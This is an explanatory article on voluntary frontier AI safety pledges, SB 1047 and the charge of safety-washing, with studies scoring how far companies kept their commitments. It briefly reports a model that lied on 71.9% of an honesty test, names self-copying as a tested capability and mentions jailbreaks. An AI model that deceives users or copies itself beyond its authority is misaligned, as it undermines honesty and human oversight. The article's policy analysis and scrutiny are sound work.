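# Signing voluntary AI safety pledges while opposing binding rules: the charge of safety-washing

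## The pledges and the difference between soft and hard law

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed pledges about the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Almost all are soft law, which consists of declarations, commitments and codes that state how signatories should behave but that no one can legally enforce. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties, which create legal obligations. The American officials who arranged the earliest company pledges presented them as a first step towards binding rules. Critics charge that some signatories use such pledges to improve their reputations and delay regulation while opposing binding rules, a practice known as safety-washing.

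On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI and fifteen other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047. Under the bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not release a very large model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

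OpenAI objected mostly to who would make and police the rule, and did not dispute its aim. It argued that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. OpenAI cited the Bletchley Declaration, a declaration that governments had signed at Seoul, and the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had given the White House as evidence that national and international work was under way, but it left out its own Seoul promise. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

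Did OpenAI contradict itself? That depends on what it had promised, which takes some close reading.

### The White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration

The first of the pledges dates from July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The last two commitments were to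 prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Outsiders could check whether the companies kept some of these commitments. The last is closer to a business plan than a safety measure, and none of the eight commits a company to holding a model back.

The scope was also narrow. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that these commitments didn't cover. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability also signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The version for that round, the White House's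 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, sets the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model, so companies behind the leaders are covered too. It also adds qualifiers, for instance that companies would share information only in a manner consistent with their contractual obligations.

Governments made their own pledge that November at Bletchley Park in England, the first in a series of summit declarations that by 2026 included one made in New Delhi. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a notable joint statement from that group of states. They committed to much less in response. They "affirm" that AI should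 be safe, "resolve" to cooperate, and "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". Each country would build its own policies, which the signatories recognised might differ with national circumstances.

The declaration does not prohibit any AI system, use or level of risk, and it sets no deadline for the governments that signed it to regulate. A signatory could comply without passing any AI law.

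### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen signatories from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and MLex (2025) reported the addition of Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai the following February, which made twenty. In the text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies repeat the eight White House items in condensed form and then add what those lacked, a rule for stopping. Each company was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when they pass a threshold, before the next summit, in France. (Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).)

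The two most important clauses are II and IV. In clause II, the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In clause IV, they commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

The Seoul text looks like it sets a red line, meaning an AI behaviour, use or level of risk that someone declares unacceptable whatever the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the view that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed, and dates its arrival in AI policy to Seoul. The comparison is imperfect because a weapons ban sets the same line for every party and prohibits nerve agents however good the safeguards are. Under the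 Seoul text, a company may release a model that could help someone build a weapon once the safeguards are good enough.

Under the Seoul pledge, each company sets its own risk thresholds, which it may define in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The company also assesses how close its model is to those thresholds. Under clause IV, signatories may go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A company can later revise its approach, including its thresholds, because the signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided it explains its reasons publicly. It can also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

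There are some outside checks. Companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they arrived at them, and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But no outsider has to approve the thresholds, and none has the authority to rule that a company has exceeded one. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this objection within days of the summit. In remarks relayed in *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), she called it "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it, and wanted institutions that could draw the line on behalf of the people affected.

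The frameworks that followed support at least the factual half of this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so the thresholds are inconsistent. OpenAI is a useful example because its numbers are public. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind its thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company at 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The closest OpenAI had to a risk tolerance was a definition of severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it had not explicitly tied its thresholds to that definition. The corresponding figure in SB 1047 for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was $500 million. The two figures serve somewhat different purposes, but a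 gap of several hundredfold suggests how much the definition of severe harm depends on who writes it.

At Seoul, twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took this as a sign that regulators were ready to challenge the companies' self-imposed limits. However, the agreement was another nonbinding statement, and it did not set any thresholds itself.

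### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Voluntary" and "binding" are imprecise terms for comparing texts like these. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a more precise comparison by placing rules on three scales.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others can bring legal claims and seek remedies when the actor breaks it. Precision is how exactly the rule specifies the conduct. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". Delegation is how much authority third parties such as courts, arbitrators or agencies have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. All three are matters of degree, and a text can be high on one and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but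 it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and expressly not binding.

Here is a rough placement of the AI texts, with SB 1047 for comparison.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low: voluntary | Middling: named tasks, loosely described | Low: outside experts help to test but decide nothing |
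| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low: governments "affirm" and "resolve" | Low | Low: more summits and a research network |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low: voluntary | Middling on procedure, low on where the thresholds lie | Low: outside input "as appropriate" |
| SB 1047, vetoed | High | Mixed: exact scope, open-ended "unreasonable risk" | High: auditors, a state agency, the Attorney General |

The bill was more precise than the pledges in places. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. But its central prohibition relied on the term "unreasonable risk", which is hardly more exact than "intolerable" risk. Such vague standards are common in hard law. Abbott and colleagues cite the ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute. That ban works because courts and agencies have built up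 precedent about what the phrase means. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no court or agency has authority to interpret a rule, the actors it is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves.

This partly resolves the OpenAI case. At Seoul the company promised to stop at a limit it would set and assess itself. Under SB 1047 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, show the Attorney General its unredacted safety protocol on request, and answer to the state for a standard it did not control. It could keep the promise and oppose the bill without logical contradiction. Wiener therefore gave the pledges too much credit in saying that the bill "codifies" them, since it would have shifted the judgment from the company to the state. The critics want that shift, and a company's resistance to it is their main evidence of safety-washing.

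Legal commitments bind to different degrees. Parties to the UN climate convention accepted a legal duty to act on greenhouse gases, but one that lets them first consider their own "national and regional development priorities". Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Seoul proviso that approaches "may evolve" resembles these escape clauses, though the Seoul text is not legally binding. Lawyers generally classify texts by legal obligation alone, so they would count a vague treaty without a court as hard law, whereas Abbott and colleagues consider it partly soft.

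A rule can be binding without being enforced. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can ask whether legal form makes people comply. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its duties would have bound developers even if the Attorney General had never brought a case. A company can also fully keep a voluntary promise. A rule's strictness is separate from its legal force too, since a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a statute.

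### How long the White House commitments last

In both the July and September versions of the White House commitments, the companies "intend" their commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no such provision. It makes the pledge a temporary measure until there is law, and the Biden administration presented it that way. In July the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it called them a bridge to government action.

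Because the pledge states an intention rather than a duty, a company could drop its commitments early without breaking the pledge's terms. Nobody is responsible for deciding which regulations cover "substantially the same issues", and it is unclear whether a state law would count. The administration spoke of bipartisan legislation, which suggests Congress. On that reading, OpenAI's call for federal rules in place of SB 1047 fits the pledge well enough. But the clause is not limited to federal law. Read broadly, it would have covered SB 1047 at least on testing and the security of model weights, and in that case OpenAI was opposing the kind of law that was supposed to replace its pledge.

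On either reading, the companies took on no duty to help bring about the law. A signatory could campaign against every such regulation without breaking its pledge, and if it won, the voluntary commitments would stay in effect for longer.

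## What safety-washing means and how the charge is argued

Safety-washing means using safety pledges to gain a reputation, or relief from regulation, that the signatory's conduct has not earned. To support the charge, critics have to show that the signatory sought or received more credit than it deserved. Signing a pledge and then opposing a law isn't enough to show this, since the law may be a bad one.

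### From greenwashing to ethics washing

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved on laundry. Reusing towels probably does help the environment a little, so a practice can be greenwashing and still do some good. The complaint about AI pledges most resembles what *Eco-Frauds*, a study of corporate greenwashing, calls "political spin", in which a company advertises its green commitments while lobbying against environmental rules.

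The technology industry's version got its name in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner's complaint was that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate had found ethics an easy substitute. He illustrated it with both a company and a public body. On a conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The European Commission, meanwhile, planned to base new AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for the implementation of those rights in digital technology. In his view the Commission was treating legal rights as ethical advice, with a vague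 threat of stricter regulation if companies ignored it often enough. (The expert group that wrote the guidelines also dropped its proposed red lines from the final text.)

Wagner thought some ethical commitments could be taken seriously, and he listed six minimum criteria for them. Those who make a commitment should involve the relevant stakeholders early and regularly, accept independent outside oversight, openly explain the reasons for their decisions, and keep to a stable set of standards whose selection they can justify. The commitment must not replace fundamental rights, and it should state how it relates to existing law, particularly where the two conflict. The Seoul commitments do poorly on outside oversight and somewhat better on openness.

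Critics can make the accusation lazily. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was on the rise but criticised a reaction to it, "ethics bashing", in which critics trivialise ethics itself. She identified three misunderstandings behind this reaction. Critics treat ethics as a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour, set moral philosophy against political representation and organising as if people had to choose, and dismiss moral philosophy as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical answers. Similarly, a critic who assumes that every safety framework is public relations has no reason to check whether its tests work. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, worries that criticism of AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. That worry applies less to complaints about pledges,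 because particular organisations signed a particular text.

"Safety-washing" began with a broader meaning than signing pledges while opposing binding rules. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post from January 2023, applied the term to misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. One of its examples, which involves no pledge or lobbying against a law, is a company that sets up a safety team, features it in the media and gives it little power.

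Machine-learning researchers also use the word for presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for benchmarks that make this possible. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests into a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks matched their rankings on that score. For MT-Bench, a common measure of whether a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. The ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench measured hardly anything separate from ability. A developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher MT-Bench score as a safety improvement. This is also a way to claim unearned credit for safety, but a company can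 do it without having made any pledge.

### Four things that resemble safety-washing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false. The European Union's signature on the Bletchley Declaration fits this definition. But the EU was already far along in developing a binding AI Act, which it adopted the following year, so it is very unlikely to have used the declaration to avoid making law.

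Hypocrisy is a gap between what people preach and what they do. A legislator who votes to ban AI-generated campaign advertisements and then runs one is being hypocritical but not safety-washing, because the legislator supported the binding rule and has no safety pledge that could deflect criticism.

Companies can also break promises without any scheme. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, attributes the erosion of pledges to competition, because a company that pauses loses ground to rivals that don't. If a company skips a promised test because a rival is about to launch, admits it publicly, and has never lobbied on the subject, it has broken its word. But "safety-washing" is the wrong name for this, because the company isn't taking credit for the test or escaping a law.

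Regulatory capture happens when a public agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes for four decades until deregulation in 1978. It protected the established airlines by keeping new competitors off the main routes. Those airlines benefited from binding rules and didn't need a voluntary pledge.

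### The charge in four premises

Critics usually make the accusation in a sentence or two. In July 2023, a few days after the first White House commitments, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted a part in developing "the test by which they will be graded". She also contrasted America's voluntary measures with the law that Europe was about to pass. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

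1. The pledge constrains the signatory very little.
2. The signatory resists an enforceable rule on the same conduct.
3. It signed in order to gain legitimacy and forestall law, meaning to keep lawmakers from acting or to get them to act less strictly.
4. The pledge does forestall law.

A pledge can constrain a company little, either because it requires little or because the company does not comply. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. That finding bears on whether they do what they promised. The charge also requires that a company oppose binding rules on the same conduct its pledge covers. A company that promised to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and then lobbies against a copyright bill, has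 not resisted an enforceable version of its pledge.

These premises support two charges. Premises 1 to 3 support a charge about motive, that the signatory made an undemanding promise in order to avoid law. Premises 1, 2 and 4 support a charge about effect, that the promise delayed or weakened the law, whatever the signatory intended. People tend to conflate the two. For example, *Ethics washing*, an entry in ACT Wiki, a reference work for corporate treasurers, defines the term as overstating an organisation's ethical concerns and actions, potentially with the "effect - or intention" of delaying law. Yew and Judge (2025) are more careful in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, noting that calling something washing can depend on whether its rhetoric exaggerates or conceals what a practice does, whereas calling an argument a pretext can depend on the speaker's intentions.

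The charge that a company signed a pledge to avoid regulation can be true without the charge that the pledge delayed a law, and vice versa. A company might sign purely to stall a bill that the legislature then passes anyway. Or it might sincerely believe that nobody yet knows how to write a good law and sign a pledge as the best available substitute, only for legislators to treat the pledge as a reason to wait, leaving the public without a law.

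The charges about motive and effect also need different evidence. Internal documents would help establish motive, as would a pattern of behaviour unlikely in a sincere company. Establishing effect requires estimating what lawmakers would have done without the pledge. The pledge might even have sped them up. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that showing a practice works voluntarily is crucial for writing it into law later, because it gives lawmakers evidence that a rule is workable.

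A recent pledge shows how hard it can be to establish all four premises. In September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls on models, outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Within days, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, objected that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted and circulated the pledge, that it had no penalties or timeline, and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes (Khanna, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written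 for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the pledge a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Khanna has a good case that the pledge constrains little, although outside evaluation could matter if the companies submit to it. The charge of resisting law fits the president better than the companies. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, whereas Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, described the leaders of the major developers as calling for a slowdown and for government regulation. This doesn't clear the companies, because they could call for regulation in general and still fight each actual bill. If Khanna is right about Zuckerberg's role in the drafting, Zuckerberg may have wanted to hold off law, but he may equally have wanted standards that engineers can follow. He told reporters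 that the pledge was "a start". It is harder still to show that the pledge prevents legislation. Duball reports that Congress was already at an impasse and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive", so if Congress passes nothing, it may well have passed nothing without the pledge too.

### What counts as resisting a rule

Premise 2 covers several kinds of behaviour, some of which are much better evidence than others. The clearest is opposition to any binding rule, because no redrafting would satisfy the signatory. Few companies openly take this position. Even one that does may sincerely believe that any law would do more harm than good, so critics still need some test of its motive.

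Opposing one bill is much weaker evidence of safety-washing than making a series of objections that together rule out any binding rule. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to California's SB 1047, and that preference could be sincere. The charge would be stronger against a company that opposed state bills on the grounds that regulation should be federal, then opposed federal bills as premature.

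A signatory can also try to weaken a bill, even while supporting it in public. Yew and Judge cite two arguments that could serve this purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in response to SB 1047 in 2024 that the immaturity of the science of testing AI models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google told the EU that developers who prioritised privacy-protecting techniques would struggle to show that they met the draft AI Act's data requirements. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use such technical points to steer regulators towards voluntary standards. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and Amodei and Google may both have been right about the difficulties. It helps to ask which provision a proposed amendment would remove, because fixing a badly drafted definition is different from removing a penalty. If a company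 has promised to test its models and asks lawmakers to drop the penalty for not testing them, it is resisting an enforceable version of its own promise.

The last kind of resistance is to replace a strict law with a milder one. In the United States this is often done through federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Unlike forestalling, preemption involves passing a law, so a company that backs it can truthfully say that it supports regulation. Whether the company is dodging its pledge depends on what the milder law requires. A modest national law could protect more people than a strict law in one state, but one that cancelled the states' testing rules without replacing them would protect fewer.

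### Three invented companies

Three hypothetical companies, Arden, Brock and Calder, have each promised to test every new model to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that can.

Arden runs every test and has shelved an expensive model that failed. It also lobbies against every AI bill it hears of. Arden is not safety-washing, because its pledge constrains it and it has earned its reputation. One can still object to the lobbying, because Arden could drop the tests next year and opponents of regulation can cite its good record when they argue for leaving the whole industry alone, including rivals that test nothing. Those are reasons to want a law, but they don't make Arden's promise a sham. Arden would be safety-washing if it had promised only what it would have done anyway and had never had to give anything up because of a test, since keeping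 such a pledge proves very little.

Brock skips the tests it pledged to run and lobbies for a law that would force every company, including Brock, to run them. The four-premise charge fails here because Brock is asking for the enforceable rule. Brock is still safety-washing by the definition if it keeps advertising the pledge to customers, because it is claiming a reputation it hasn't earned. If Brock instead admits that it stopped testing and says it can't afford to resume until its rivals must test too, it has broken a promise but isn't safety-washing.

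Calder backs AI regulation, but only a bill that requires what it already does. Its support is weak evidence of good faith, because the bill would require almost no change from Calder and might inconvenience its competitors. The bill would still have some value, because it would stop Calder from lowering its standards later. Classifying Calder requires comparing the bill with the company's pledge. If Calder does test every model and withhold those that fail, as it promised, its bill would turn the pledge into law, and the company is not resisting an enforceable version of it. But if Calder tests only its flagship models, backs a bill that covers only those, and fights a stricter bill that covers the rest, it is opposing an enforceable version of its own pledge, even though it can accurately tell reporters that it supports AI regulation.

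## Whether signatories keep their voluntary pledges

Arden, Brock and Calder are easy to classify because the examples specify which tests they ran. Outsiders seldom know which tests a real company ran, so they rely mostly on what it publishes. Published documents show fairly well whether a promise was demanding but are much weaker evidence of whether the company kept it, which makes it hard to test the premise that pledges constrain signatories very little.

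### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments. They applied these to sixteen companies (the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024), giving 480 scores. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and no point if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

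The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Those six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. The highest score outside the Forum was IBM's 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, with full marks for red-teaming (three points), sharing information (four), rewarding outsiders who report flaws (two) and marking AI-generated content (four). It lost one of three points on securing model weights because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal them. It lost two of seven on public reporting. The safety report on its o1 model discussed safety challenges but did not describe the model's limitations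 comprehensively, and its usage policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones. It lost another point because it had set up a Safety and Security Committee but had published nothing about empowering a trust and safety team. The last point it lost, which no company earned, was for helping citizens to understand the technology. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but Wang and colleagues judged that it covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limits or impact.

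None of those five misses is strong evidence that OpenAI broke a promise, and some of the 25 points are weak evidence that it kept one. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research by writing its Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy. Two assessments conflict on its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (July 2024), independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues credited the company with including them, citing a document from 2023.

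These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep all its other promises and still score badly if it didn't disclose that it had. A company can also score too well, because the researchers excluded leaks and press reports. According to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, and a whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI still got full marks for red-teaming, largely for its report on a different model, o1.

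Secrecy is most defensible on the commitment where companies did worst. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies at zero, and publishing one's defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. (Their results section gives the average as 23%. The difference is what one gets by awarding Palantir full marks instead of zero. Palantir, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models, so they gave it the points by default.)

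The problem goes beyond Palantir, because the White House asked much the same of companies in quite different businesses. Half of Palantir's 14 points came by default. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar measures, but those whose models make no audio or images, including Anthropic, got full marks automatically. The eight companies whose models do make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Excluding the automatic marks therefore doesn't change the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that companies did best on marking content and worst on securing weights.

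Vague wording made some of the promises easy to keep. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies technically met most commitments, and that even a bug bounty that excluded many model problems "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. He also found what look like plain omissions. The commitments mention testing whether a model can copy itself, but neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to do so. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

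Even a perfect score wouldn't show that signing had changed what a company did, because nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which they have good commercial reasons to do anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signers' existing practices better. The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and come with public reports on what the company did and whether signing had changed it.

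The White House's newest pledge, the Joint Commitment of September 2026, has since gained a timetable, which the 2023 text lacked. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. It is too early to judge whether the companies are keeping these commitments.

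### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Each signatory of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025, and this can be checked without a scoring rubric. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight of the twenty signatories that had not done so. METR, a research nonprofit that helped develop the idea of such frameworks, identifies the eight as of December 2025 in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately, which is why some counts give six defaulters instead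 of eight.

Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework well over a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index covers only nine companies, so it doesn't show whether the other four have published frameworks since December.

Z.ai and the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, are subject to binding rules. Under a 2023 Chinese regulation described by Zhang and colleagues, companies must register public-facing generative models and pass a security assessment before release. But the regulation deals mainly with content and security, and less with the catastrophic risks that the Seoul frameworks were to cover. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess models before making them public. Zhang and colleagues cite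 a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. As with the White House scores, a lack of published results does not prove that a company broke its pledge, because these companies promised to run assessments and may have done so privately.

The Seoul deadline probably had some effect. xAI produced a draft framework in February 2025, the month of the summit, though Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders, and a fuller version followed six months late. But Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul pledge existed, so the pledge did not prompt all twelve published frameworks.

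Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. In a company-by-company summary of the Seoul pledge, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Anthropic and xAI had, by their own account, substantially implemented their frameworks, and that OpenAI was still implementing its own. It could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

### Grading the frameworks

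*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases like "may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

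Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

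The scores are better evidence of how much the companies promised than of whether they kept their promises. The median score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke four-fifths of its promises, because nobody at Seoul promised to meet the standards of the nuclear industry. The researchers also assessed only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. But the low scores aren't just the result of an impossible benchmark, since a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

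The frameworks are also weak on the most important part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to stop. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most qualify significant steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index used a looser method. The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. For each AI developer in the index that signed at Seoul, the table shows the index's grade for safety frameworks beside the earlier score.

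| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of framework (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*) | Safety framework grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | D |
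| Z.ai | Not a signatory | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

The last two columns rank the companies in nearly the same order, but they are not independent. The institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria for this part of the index and drew on its evidence. The institute is also an advocacy group, and its panel included the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The grades combine promises with conduct. Z.ai received a D- without a framework, partly because reviewers gave it credit for having a safety team and signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those signatures as "generic", but they still gave Z.ai a slightly better grade than its conduct alone would have earned.

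The experts mainly criticized the better frameworks because nobody independent can enforce them. For example, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, although the board of directors can reverse the leadership's decision. At Google DeepMind, reviewers couldn't tell who had the authority to stop a release.

### Promises reinterpreted and rewritten

xAI provides the clearest case of a company missing its own standard. In August 2025 it set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's justification was that the model was for coding and the threshold didn't apply. Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks such policies, replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts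 as an agent. xAI had also removed some limits before they could bind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version a month later no longer contained them.

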